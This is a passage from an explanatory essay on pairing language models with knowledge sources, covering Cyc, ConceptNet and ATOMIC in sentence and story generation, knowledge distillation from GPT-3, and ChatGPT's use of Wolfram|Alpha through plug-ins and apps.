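General-purpose inference is also extremely slow in a language as expressive as Cyc's, so Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through dozens of links. Lenat reported that the general reasoner had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that his team had switched it off about ten years earlier. In practice, Cyc's inferences also depend on whether its staff have built a fast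 method for the kind of question being asked.

### What Lenat and Marcus thought language models lacked

Lenat and Marcus traced the faults of language models to poor knowledge, reasoning and models of how the world works. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its answers, revising its beliefs and keeping contexts apart, and judged that the language models of 2023 struggled with most of them.

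Not all of their examples point to missing knowledge. ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It had just stated the relevant fact, so it probably failed to use that knowledge. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They explain this error by saying that nobody writes down something so obvious, which is closer to Ding and colleagues' worry about GPT-3. Both examples are now too old to be strong evidence about current models.

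Analogy is one of the 16 abilities. Lenat and Marcus argue that comparing things from distant fields requires a vast range of knowledge, which supports Ding and colleagues' suggestion that a lack of knowledge limits analogies. But they give no example of Cyc making an analogy. A formal language can express a causal link between two facts, but the system must still find another field with the same link.

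### Five ways to connect a model with Cyc

Lenat and Marcus proposed five ways to combine the two kinds of system. Most of them require a program that can turn ordinary English into CycL.

| Purpose | How it would work | Requires English to CycL? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Cyc looks for arguments against what the model has written, and the model does the same for Cyc | Yes |
| Supplying training data | Cyc derives millions or billions of commonsense statements, and developers train a model on them | No, only CycL to English |
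| Translating text into logic | The model drafts assertions in CycL, and Cyc repairs them and tests whether it can already prove or disprove them | Yes, this is the translation itself |
| Extending inference | Cyc derives new consequences from the latest statements in a conversation and passes them to the model | Yes |
| Explaining answers | Cyc finds a chain of reasoning for an answer and gives the source of each step | Yes |

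Training data was the most practical of these in 2023, since Cyc already had templates for turning CycL into stiff but readable English. Those templates could also help train a model to translate English into CycL. Cyc would put one of its own assertions into English, the model would translate the sentence back into CycL, and the original assertion would serve as the correct answer.

Cyc would supply reasons for believing a language model's answer, but the model might have reached that answer in a quite different way, a limit that Lenat and Marcus do not discuss. Such reasons can still be useful. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, researchers had found many unreliable statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain these links, one of which led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. That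 chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in their records. The project did not use a language model, but a model's guesses could take the place of the statistical links.

### The cost of writing common sense by hand

The most common objection to Cyc is how much work it took. By Lenat and Marcus's account, a team of logicians and programmers needed four decades and 2,000 person-years, and larger teams generally got less done. *Cyc*, a 2025 critical history by Yuxi Liu, puts the total at 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. Each rule took less than seven dollars and about eight minutes of work on average, but common sense requires an enormous number of rules.

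Lenat (1995) described a plan to write a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to learn more by reading, beginning in the mid-1990s. In 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of assertions, but people still checked each new axiom by hand. Liu concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and perhaps never will.

In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus accepts that Cyc will not simply replace language models, but argues that someone still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. Lenat and Marcus point out that the number of assertions understates what Cyc can do, because a single step of inference could produce tens of billions of further statements. This is a better reply to the complaint about Cyc's size than to the complaint about its gaps, because Cyc cannot infer a conclusion whose premises nobody has entered.

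Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. Outsiders cannot easily measure the gaps, because Cyc is proprietary. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenCyc, the public version, contained only a small fraction of the whole. The paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, most of whom wanted a carefully curated knowledge resource, a goal compatible with Cyc's.

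Cyc has nevertheless found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart indicated that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. Cycorp now advertises products for hospital operations and supply chains. In narrow fields like these, a customer can supply the missing domain knowledge, which is much harder for open-ended writing.

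Another objection is that language models may acquire common sense without anyone writing it down. The Winograd schema challenge, a test of common sense, asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences like those about the horse and the barn. Chaudhri and colleagues report that programs now do well on it without any explicit store of common sense. They take this as a sign that the test no longer measures common sense, but it could equally mean that this kind of problem doesn't require explicit rules. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc, and Chaudhri and colleagues consider the question still open.

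### Turning text into logic

Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a particular date. The result looked almost right at first, but it left out "you" and listed the date as what had touched the object. Some of the relations also had the wrong names or the wrong number of elements. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English unaided, but they did not report trying this.

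Ribeiro and Forbus (2021), in *Combining Analogy with Language Models for Knowledge Extraction*, had already built a system in which a language model helps fill an ontology. They used NextKB, a knowledge base that includes material from OpenCyc and stores its facts in CycL. They selected about 66,600 general facts from NextKB and 2,679 articles about common things from Simple English Wikipedia.

The system first looks for sentences that mention the same things as a fact it already has. For example, it pairs "Male deer have antlers" with the fact that antlers are a body part of male deer. A parser turns the sentence into logic, and the system stores the parts that seem to express the fact. When a new sentence has a similar structure, an analogical mapping program aligns it with the stored example and infers a corresponding fact. A sentence about lions and manes could yield a fact about the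 lion's body.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, helps to choose between meanings, such as a mouse the animal and a computer mouse. In the full version of the system, it also filters out implausible facts, which it learned to recognise by training on true facts and corrupted copies of them. One annotator judged a random 8% of the new facts.

| System | New facts judged correct |
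|---|---|
| Neural network that classifies relations | 17.1% |
| BERT trained to classify relations | 20.8% |
| T5, a small language model trained to write facts directly | 26.0% |
| Analogy, with BERT choosing meanings | 45.7% |
| The same, with BERT also filtering facts | 71.4% |

Analogy was especially useful where examples were scarce. The knowledge base had four facts relating a kind of animal to what it eats, and the system added 156. Almost 95% of the relations in the knowledge base had fewer than 100 facts each, so a method that learns from a few examples is valuable.

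The gain over T5 is smaller when measured by the number of correct facts. T5 produced 6,772 new facts, of which an estimated 1,800 were correct, and the analogical system without the filter produced 4,458, of which an estimated 2,000 were correct. The main advantage was that people would have far fewer errors to remove. Even with the filter, more than a quarter of the facts were wrong, and the analogical system had found facts for only 58 of the 3,745 relations. About 42% of its errors came from parsing the sentences, the step at which GPT-3 also failed.

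GPT-3, BERT and T5 are very old, and newer models can probably translate text into logic much more reliably. Chaudhri and colleagues report promising systems that use language models to turn documents into formal knowledge and check it for inconsistencies. The researchers still want people to review the results, because a well-formed assertion can misstate what the document's author meant. If this works, it will do more to weaken the objection about cost than any defence of hand entry has.

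### An untested coupling and an open alternative

Lenat and Marcus did not compare a language model with and without Cyc. Two years later, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described their proposal in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* as purely an idea for the future. A controlled test would have to separate the effect of Cyc's facts from that of its inferences. For example, one version of the prompt could contain only the rules about first steps and smiles, and another could add Cyc's conclusion. A current model would almost certainly answer the question about first steps and smiles without help, so the test would also need questions that the model gets wrong.

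Tudor and colleagues favour s(CASP), an open-source program that also reasons with rules and exceptions but is much simpler than Cyc's collection of reasoners. Researchers have combined it with language models, which translate between English and logic. In one chatbot, the model recognises that the conversation is about the film *Titanic*, and a rule suggests *Catch Me If You Can* as the next topic because Leonardo DiCaprio stars in both.

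Tudor and colleagues call this analogical reasoning, but it falls short of Gentner's definition because it rests on a shared actor rather than a shared system of relations. Their other example comes closer, connecting *Titanic* with a Batman film because a hero in each sacrifices himself for others, and the language model supplied this connection.

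## ConceptNet and ATOMIC in sentence and story generation

Cyc's staff wrote common sense as logic, one assertion at a time. ConceptNet and ATOMIC gathered much of theirs from the public, in everyday words. Neither comes with reasoning programs like Cyc's, but a language model can learn directly from their entries. From 2019, researchers tested whether this helped models write sensible sentences and stories. These tests require the model to produce its own text, so they are closer to Ding and colleagues' question than the tests in *KnowledgePrompts*, which added ConceptNet paths to multiple-choice analogies.

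### What the two collections contain

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from the public. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with more than 21 million links between 8 million words and phrases. Each link is a triple, such as (dog, has a, tail) or (net, used for, catching fish), with one of 36 core relations.

ConceptNet holds less common sense than its total number of links suggests, since 18.1 million of them come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, and account for most of ConceptNet's vocabulary in many languages. Facts such as "a wheel is part of a car" come mainly from Open Mind Common Sense and from online games designed to collect them. Most entries also don't separate a word's meanings, so "lead" is a single node for both the metal and going first.

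*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) takes about 24,000 common events from stories, books and other text, and replaces the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Paid online workers wrote down what probably happened before and after each event, producing 877,108 triples with nine relations. The table shows answers for seven of these relations for the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment".

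| Question | Workers' answers |
|---|---|
| Why did X do this? | To be nice |
| How does X feel afterwards? | Good |
| How does Y feel? | Flattered |
| What does X want to do next? | Chat with Y |
| What does Y want to do next? | Compliment X back |
| What happens to Y? | Y smiles |
| What is X like? | Flattering, caring |

Sap and colleagues asked people for commonsense knowledge because ordinary text leaves much of it out. When other workers checked a sample of the answers, they accepted 86.2%.

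### CommonGen and the dog that throws a frisbee

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of common sense in writing. The model receives three to five everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and has to write a sentence that uses them all to describe an ordinary scene. A person might write that a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it. Models of the time wrote fluent sentences in which the dog threw the frisbee or someone massaged a table.

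The dataset has 35,141 sets of words, most of them taken from captions of pictures and videos. No two words that appear together in a test example appear together in the training data, so a model cannot reuse a scene from its training. The main score, SPICE, measures how closely the objects and relations in a sentence match those in sentences that people wrote for the same words. The best model, Google's T5-Large, used 95.29% of the words it received but scored only 28.86 on SPICE. Human sentences scored 52.43 when compared with one another.

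When T5 writes about a dog throwing a frisbee, the error may come from missing knowledge about who throws frisbees, or only from a failure to combine four words correctly. Lin and colleagues treat these as separate difficulties, but the score does not distinguish them.

They also found that ConceptNet had hardly any direct links between the words in about 60% of the five-word test sets. About three quarters of the direct links were general ones, such as "related to", which don't indicate who does the throwing. Paths of two links connected far more of the words, but a system that follows them must filter out the irrelevant ones.

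### How KG-BART uses the graph

*KG-BART*, by Liu, Wan and colleagues (2020), adds ConceptNet to BART, a language model from 2019. Given the words "river", "fish", "net" and "catch", the language model GPT-2 wrote "A fish is catching in a net". ConceptNet links fishing with using a net, which should help a model treat the fish as the thing caught and the net as the tool.

The system first finds the words in ConceptNet and builds a small graph of the relations between them. It then builds a second graph by adding neighbouring words that could describe them. A word may have thousands of neighbours, so the system ranks them by how similar they are to the whole set. With "ski", "skier" and "mountain", it ranks "snowy" above "flat" as a description of the mountain.

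Another program turns each node into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its place in the graph. For two of the given words i and j, the system represents their relation as the difference between their vectors:

r = vᵢ − vⱼ

This gives every pair a relation, including pairs that ConceptNet does not link directly. It also means a label such as "used for" reaches the model only through the positions of the vectors. Extra layers in BART use the first graph while the model processes the input words, and both graphs while it generates the sentence. Unlike the models in *KnowledgePrompts*, KG-BART learns how to use the graph during training.

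| Measure | BART | KG-BART | Human sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (overlap with human wording) | 26.3 | 30.9 | 44.9 |
| SPICE | 30.6 | 32.7 | 63.5 |
| Share of given words used | 97.35% | 98.68% | 99.31% |
| Average human rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.02 | 4.27 | not rated |

These scores come from an earlier version of the test set, so they cannot be compared with T5's 28.86. KG-BART scored higher than BART on every measure, but its SPICE score was still much closer to BART's than to that of human sentences.

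The graph may not account for all of the gain. KG-BART also had an extra stage of training, in which it was trained to restore hidden words in groups of concepts. Without this stage, its BLEU-4 score was 27.9, and about two thirds of its lead over BART disappeared. Because the stage used vectors from ConceptNet, the effect of the graph is hard to separate from the effect of the extra training. A BART model with the same extra training and no graph would have been a fairer baseline.

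The human ratings have a different weakness. Three people rated sentences generated from 100 sets of words, and one of their four criteria was whether a sentence included descriptive words. KG-BART's second graph is meant to supply such words, so a sentence about a "snowy mountain" could earn a higher rating without being more plausible.

Liu, Wan and colleagues also gave RoBERTa KG-BART's sentences as background for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 76.22% to 79.31%. But Lin and colleagues had already raised it from 76.9% to 78.4% with sentences from UniLM, which doesn't use a knowledge graph. Some of the benefit therefore came from adding a relevant sentence, whether or not a graph was used to generate it.

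### Stories from a model trained on triples

Commonsense triples can also be used only as training data, as AnalogyKB's word pairs were for RoBERTa-Large. In *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used templates to turn triples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC into about 1.2 million training sentences. For example, (telephone, used for, communication) became "telephone is used for communication". They trained a small version of GPT-2 on these sentences and then on 88,344 five-sentence stories. To test the model, they gave it the first sentence of a story and had it write the other four.

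One story began with a man driving around in the snow. In the full model's version, his car breaks down, he calls a tow truck, and it takes him home. In the version from a model without the commonsense training, he picks up a young woman and then discovers that he has lost his ID. Judges compared 200 such pairs for logic and preferred the full model's story in 48% of them and the other model's in 29%.

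The full model had learned something about relations, not just which words go together. It was tested on pairs containing a reworded ConceptNet fact and a version with the wrong relation, such as a car accident leading to an injury and an injury leading to a car accident. It assigned a higher probability to the correct version 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the model without the commonsense sentences.

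The model was also trained to tell real stories from ones with shuffled, replaced or repeated sentences, which produced a similar gain in logic without adding any commonsense facts. Judges preferred the full model to a version without this training in 48.5% of pairs, and the other version in 25.5%. GPT-2's illogical stories were therefore at least partly due to poor organisation, which more facts would not necessarily fix. The model without commonsense training was given no substitute for those 1.2 million sentences, so sentences of some other kind might also have helped.

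### COMET and the source of its knowledge

ConceptNet and ATOMIC cannot list every event, so *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) trains a language model to write new entries. The model starts from GPT, the first in the GPT series, and learns to produce the third part of a triple from the first two. Given "take a nap" and "causes", for instance, it should write "have energy". After training, it can also complete triples about events that nobody has entered.

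People accepted 77.5% of COMET's single best answers for new ATOMIC events, compared with 86.2% of human-written entries. They accepted 91.7% of its answers for ConceptNet, although about 41% of those answers repeated triples from the training data. It also made odd mistakes, such as giving "your finger" as the location of a finger.

Much of COMET's knowledge came from GPT's original training on ordinary text, while the triples taught it which kinds of statement to produce. The only training triple about mangoes connected them with salsa, yet COMET wrote that a mango is a fruit. A version trained only on the triples wrote that it is a spice. With 10% of the ATOMIC training data, COMET did almost as well on an automatic measure of overlap with human answers as the triples-only version did with all the data.

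### Extracting a knowledge base from GPT-3

If a language model already contains commonsense facts, it might be able to generate a knowledge base itself. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with GPT-3. The largest version generated 165,000 events, prompted each time with ten examples from a pool of 100 human-written ones. A smaller, cheaper version then generated ten completions for each event under each of seven ATOMIC relations. After removing duplicates and fragments, the researchers had about 6.5 million triples. They estimated the cost at $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the roughly 600,000 human-written triples with the same relations in a later version of ATOMIC.

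GPT-3 also produced nonsense, such as the inference that someone who cannot find his shirt is therefore wearing one. To remove these entries, West and colleagues collected human judgements of 10,000 triples and trained a small model, the critic, to predict which triples people would reject. They then trained GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, on each collection and had people judge its answers about new events.

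| Training entries | Number | Entries that people accepted | Trained model's answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

After strict filtering, GPT-3's collection was about four times as large as the human-written one and more accurate. The small model trained on it also did better than GPT-3 itself. People accepted 73.3% of GPT-3's answers to the same questions. The critic only rejected bad answers and added no new facts about the events, so GPT-3's main weakness on this task was that it mixed good answers with bad ones.

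This bears on Ding and colleagues' suggestion because they used a later version of GPT-3. GPT-3 could generate far more everyday causes and effects than ATOMIC contained, so an ATOMIC-style knowledge base would probably have given it few that it could not generate itself. The knowledge base might still have helped the model use the right fact when it was needed, but West and colleagues did not test this.

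The method still needed people to write the examples and supply the judgements, though it reduced their work. Acceptance measures whether an entry is plausible, not whether it is informative. When asked how someone would feel after an event, GPT-3 gave only about 2,000 different answers in more than a million entries, while people had given about 12,000 in 62,000 entries. For most of the other relations, GPT-3's answers were more varied than people's. The seven relations concern people's actions, motives and reactions. West and colleagues left physical common sense, the kind that GPT-3 needed for the gumball problem, to future work.

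### Generated statements instead of retrieved ones

*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to supply facts for each question. The prompt contained five example questions with helpful statements. For example, a question about how many wings penguins have came with the statement that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. GPT-3 then generated up to 20 statements for each new question. A second model, based on T5, answered the question once with each statement and once with none, and the answer with the highest confidence became the final one.

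In one case, the second model had to fill in the number in "the word children means [blank] or more kids". Without help from GPT-3, it answered "one". When given GPT-3's statement that "child" means one kid, it answered "two".

The researchers compared GPT-3's statements with text from other sources. NumerSense questions have a missing number to fill in, CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions are everyday statements to judge true or false, and QASC questions cover school science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

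| Added to the question | NumerSense | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.05 | 70.2 | 48.16 |
| Statements from GPT-3 | 72.47 | 73.03 | 58.32 |
| Text from another source | 65.10 | 73.3 | 76.89 |

The other source was different for each test, which explains most of the pattern. For NumerSense, it was sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts, which were often only loosely relevant. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, it was Google search results, which did about as well as GPT-3's statements. For QASC, it was the facts from which people had written the questions. These were much more useful than GPT-3's statements, but a system answering a new question would first have to find the right facts. None of the sources was ConceptNet or ATOMIC, so the experiment compares generated statements with retrieved text, not with a graph.

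GPT-3 was better at stating its knowledge than at using it. On the NumerSense development questions, it answered 60.5% correctly after seeing a few examples. T5 scored 67.5% alone and 78.0% with GPT-3's statements. GPT-3 had about 16 times as many parameters as T5, so its statements may have included facts that T5 lacked. If so, GPT-3 served in place of a purpose-built knowledge base.

Liu, Liu and colleagues described the value of outside knowledge as an open question. Earlier systems had benefited from it, but large models trained directly on a test often had the best scores without it.

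### CommonGen since 2025

These experiments all used models that are now very old. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, gave 36 newer models sets of four CommonGen words. The best, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, used 96% to 99% of the words, depending on the prompt. It did about as well as KG-BART on this measure, without a graph or any training on the task.

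Sakai and colleagues made the task harder by also specifying the order of the words. For "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", a correct answer is "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee." Even the best model followed the order only about 75% of the time, and some models wrote the same sentence for different orders. Models had less trouble with larger sets of words. In *CLEAR* (2025), methods based on GPT-4o covered 96.1% to 99.3% of the words in sets of 20 to 30.

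A sentence can have full coverage and still not make sense, such as one in which a dog throws a frisbee. On a leaderboard from USC INK Lab, which hosts CommonGen, Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, used every word in 84.11% of its answers, but GPT-4-turbo, acting as judge, rated only 17.89% of its answers as good as or better than a human sentence. Such judges can be biased. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found signs that a GPT-4o judge rewarded variety, although its instructions did not mention it.

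SPICE is also a poor guide to newer models because it measures how closely a sentence resembles a few human-written ones. Wizwand's *Constrained Text Generation on CommonGen 500 randomly sampled data (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-4 in 2024 with a SPICE score of 30.53, not far above T5's in 2019. T5 had trained on CommonGen's sentences and GPT-4 had not, so the score probably reflects GPT-4's different style as well as its common sense. GPT-4's score fell to 26.2 with retrieved material, but the listing doesn't show that the material came from a knowledge graph.

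It is therefore uncertain whether ConceptNet or ATOMIC would still improve a current model's sentences. Sakai and colleagues did not include a graph in their comparison, and KG-BART's gain over a much weaker model is little evidence about current ones. There is much less room for improvement than in 2020, and more commonsense facts would probably not fix the weaknesses that Sakai and colleagues found, which were ignoring the required order and repeating the same sentence.

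## ChatGPT as an interface to Wolfram|Alpha

Ding and colleagues gave a single example of their remedy, a prototype that let ChatGPT draw on Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram|Alpha is a question-answering service that Wolfram Research released in 2009. Unlike ConceptNet and ATOMIC, it calculates many of its answers instead of looking them up. A language model can use it through a tool call, without training on its contents.

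### How Wolfram|Alpha works out an answer

Wolfram (2023), in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, explains the service through a simple question, how far Chicago is from Tokyo. Wolfram|Alpha translates the question into Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data about cities, countries, chemicals and much else, and then runs the resulting program. The program needs the coordinates of the two cities and a method for finding the distance between them. A simple method treats the Earth as a sphere of radius R:

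d = R × arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the cities' latitudes and Δλ is the difference between their longitudes. With Chicago at 41.9° north and 87.6° west, Tokyo at 35.7° north and 139.7° east, and a radius of 3,959 miles, the formula gives about 6,300 miles.

Wolfram|Alpha therefore doesn't need an entry for each pair of cities. Storing the distances among 10,000 cities would take about 50 million triples, whereas the formula needs only 10,000 pairs of coordinates. But someone has to supply the coordinates and the formula, and Wolfram acknowledges that many things people care about have no formal representation of this kind. On those topics, he writes, ChatGPT can't rely on Wolfram|Alpha. They probably include most of the reasons a farmer might be short of money, which would have deepened GPT-3's analogy about pesticides.

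### The January 2023 demonstration

ChatGPT gave a convincing but wrong answer when asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. It was off by hundreds of miles, according to a reader's comment on the post. Wolfram put the same question to Wolfram|Alpha with a line of code, then asked ChatGPT again with Wolfram|Alpha's result added to the question. ChatGPT accepted the correction and gave the right distance when he asked once more.

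Wolfram himself noticed the error, decided where to look for the answer and added it to the chat. ChatGPT only had to repeat it, much as GPT-3 could often copy its answer from the simulator's hint in *Mind's Eye*. Wolfram doesn't report testing whether ChatGPT would also accept a false distance. A reader noticed that the post gave two figures for the correct distance, 6,313 and 6,296.06 miles. The two calculations may have used slightly different points in the cities or different models of the Earth's shape.

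The post goes through several more of ChatGPT's errors, which seem to have different causes.

| Topic of the question | ChatGPT's answer | What it probably lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Chicago to Tokyo | Wrong distance | A calculation |
| 3 to the power of 73 | Wrong number | A calculation |
| Largest countries in Central America | Wrong order | Correct use of figures it seemed to have learned |
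| Moons larger than Mercury | Confused, with a wrong conclusion | Correct use of sizes it seemed to have learned |
| Livestock in Turkey | Invented figures, with a relevant source named | The data |

Wolfram thought that ChatGPT had learned the correct data about the Central American countries but could not rank the numbers. If so, it failed to apply knowledge it had, and Wolfram|Alpha corrected the error by supplying the ranking. In that case, a program that only sorted ChatGPT's figures could also have corrected the error, without containing any facts about Central America.

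Another reader's comment suggests a failure of recall. The reader asked GPT-3 the question about moons, and it gave Mercury's diameter as about 4,879 kilometres and answered that no moon was larger. When the reader then asked about Ganymede and Titan, the names alone were enough for GPT-3 to give their diameters as 5,268 and 5,150 kilometres and describe both as larger than Mercury. This was one person's informal trial, with settings that made the output fairly random.

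The livestock example comes closest to a working system. Wolfram had ChatGPT list the facts in its answer that needed checking, looked them up in Wolfram|Alpha, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite the answer with the correct data. ChatGPT therefore chose what to look up, which Wolfram had not asked it to do for the question about Chicago and Tokyo.

### Wolfram's case for the combination

ChatGPT and Wolfram|Alpha work in very different ways, but Wolfram pointed out that both accept ordinary language. Most of Lenat and Marcus's plans for Cyc depended on a translator that did not yet exist. Wolfram|Alpha already had one because people had been typing questions into it since 2009. ChatGPT could send it a question in English, which Wolfram|Alpha would turn into exact code.

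This makes the connection easy to build, but translation errors are still possible. ChatGPT may word a question badly, or Wolfram|Alpha may misread a good one. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) found that using the service improved GPT-4's results, but such failures were still common.

Wolfram also argued that nobody should leave exact computation to a neural network. A network that has seen the distances between many cities can generalise from them, but getting the correct answer for a new pair requires an algorithm. Developers could correct individual errors, but he thought they would have to fix an almost infinite number to match even a tiny part of Wolfram|Alpha. He added that a larger network would not remove the limit set by computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes the only way to learn the result is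 to carry out every step.

The argument is strongest against a model that answers immediately. A model can instead write out intermediate steps, or write and run a program in an ordinary programming language, as GPT-4 did with the letter puzzles. So the argument supports giving a model a reliable way to calculate, but not necessarily Wolfram|Alpha. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, found that o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, did much better than GPT-4 had done with the Wolfram plug-in. Wolfram|Alpha's stored and live data are harder to replace, since a programming language doesn't include data such as Turkey's livestock figures.

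### MRKL and LangChain

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022) had already described a way to send some questions to outside programs. In this design, a small neural network called the router passes each question to the most suitable module, which can be a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. Questions that suit no specialised module go to a large general-purpose model. The researchers worked at AI21 Labs, a company that develops language models, and had built a version called Jurassic-X.

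They thought the interesting difficulty was getting the network to pass a problem to the calculator. A calculator needs exact numbers and an operation, which the network must extract from a sentence such as "I lost one ball". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this for basic arithmetic. After training only on single-digit additions, the system got every test addition right, with numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3, without a calculator, had scored 25.5% on four-digit additions and 9.3% on five-digit ones.

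The calculator made no arithmetic mistakes, so every error came from extracting the wrong numbers or operation. These errors could be frequent. A model trained on numbers written as digits scored only 15.6% when the test questions spelled them out, while one trained on spelled-out numbers scored 98.7% on digits. Karpas and colleagues concluded that handing work to an external module is feasible but requires careful training for each module. Wolfram|Alpha accepts loosely worded questions, which moves part of the extraction from the language model to the tool.

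LangChain, an open-source library for building programs around language models, offered a more direct connection by mid-January 2023. Its documentation describes a small piece of code that passes questions to Wolfram|Alpha and returns the answers. A developer can load this code as a tool for an agent, a program that uses the language model's output to determine when to call each tool. This automates the decisions that Wolfram had made by hand.

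### The March 2023 plug-in

Two and a half months after the demonstration, OpenAI and Wolfram Research released a plug-in, an outside service that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, Wolfram (2023) repeated several of his January questions, including the one about Chicago and Tokyo, and ChatGPT now answered them correctly. ChatGPT wrote a query, the plug-in ran it, and ChatGPT used the result to continue its answer. Users could open a box in the chat to see what ChatGPT had sent and received.

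The plug-in had two entry points. One passed plain English to Wolfram|Alpha, which returned text. The other ran Wolfram Language code and returned the result. Wolfram considered the first easier for ChatGPT and the second more powerful, because English becomes unwieldy for complicated requests. However, code has to be exactly right, whereas Wolfram|Alpha tolerates messy wording.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to call outside services, and Wolfram Research added written instructions for Wolfram|Alpha in the service's plug-in file. The model had to break a word problem into steps, turn them into equations with single-letter variables, and send those instead of the whole problem. For a question about how long someone would take to pay off a credit card, the instructions recommended the short form "credit card balance $9000, apr %23, $300/month". The model also had to translate other languages into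 English and tell the user whenever it used information from outside Wolfram|Alpha.

The page *Wolfram ChatGPT Plugin* reproduces a later version, which covered both entry points in one set of instructions. The instructions required the model to look up the official names of things such as species instead of inventing them, and explained how to check that a function existed. These rules probably reflect mistakes the developers had seen.

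If the first attempt failed, ChatGPT could correct code that had produced error messages, simplify a question that Wolfram|Alpha had not understood, or switch from one entry point to the other. When Wolfram asked about the size of Mercury, ChatGPT first received an answer about the wrong Mercury and then sent further queries. Under Wolfram|Alpha's current documentation for language models, if a reply lists several possible interpretations, the model should choose one and resend exactly the same words with that choice attached. It should reword the question only if none of the suggestions fits.

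This loop depends on the model detecting mistakes. An error message or an answer about the wrong Mercury is easy to detect, but a plausible figure for the wrong year or quantity is not. Wolfram advised users to always check both the query ChatGPT sent and the result it received.

He also described several failures. ChatGPT did not recognise that the plug-in could help with a DNA sequence until he told it to "Use Wolfram". It sometimes invented functions or ignored instructions, even those in capital letters. The same question could work in one session and fail in another. For a question about European flags, its code failed until he told it to use an actual list of European countries, and even then he was not sure the result was what he wanted.

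To make a map of beef production, ChatGPT got the figures from Wolfram|Alpha and copied them into its code instead of writing code that would fetch them. The map was correct, but anyone who ran the code later would still get the old figures.

In some of Wolfram's examples, the language model supplies the common sense, which reverses the roles that Ding and colleagues had imagined. Wolfram|Alpha had always had trouble with loosely worded maths problems, and ChatGPT could turn them into precise equations for Wolfram|Alpha to solve. In a problem about turkeys, ChatGPT recognised that their number could not be negative.

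### From plug-in to app

OpenAI soon replaced plug-ins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people could set up without programming. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that users could not start new plug-in conversations from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. OpenAI said that GPTs could do everything plug-ins had done. Wolfram Research released the Wolfram GPT, which gave ChatGPT access to Wolfram|Alpha and Wolfram Language and expanded on the original plug-in.

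In October 2024, Davis nevertheless wrote that, as far as he knew, no supported version of GPT-4 could still use Wolfram|Alpha. This conflicts with Wolfram Research's page about its GPT. That page is weak evidence of what worked that October, because it is undated and still has instructions for installing the GPT from the plug-in store, which OpenAI had closed. But Wolfram Research also directs readers to the Wolfram GPT as the replacement in a note added to the March 2023 post, as does its employee Michael Trott in a forum post (*Guide 5*). Davis probably did not know about the Wolfram GPT, or was thinking only of the standard version of ChatGPT.

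ChatGPT can now use Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram Research's setup guide lists an official app for ChatGPT and a similar connector for Anthropic's Claude. For Claude, the company recommends that users always allow Wolfram|Alpha queries but approve each piece of Wolfram Language code before it runs.

### Computation-augmented generation

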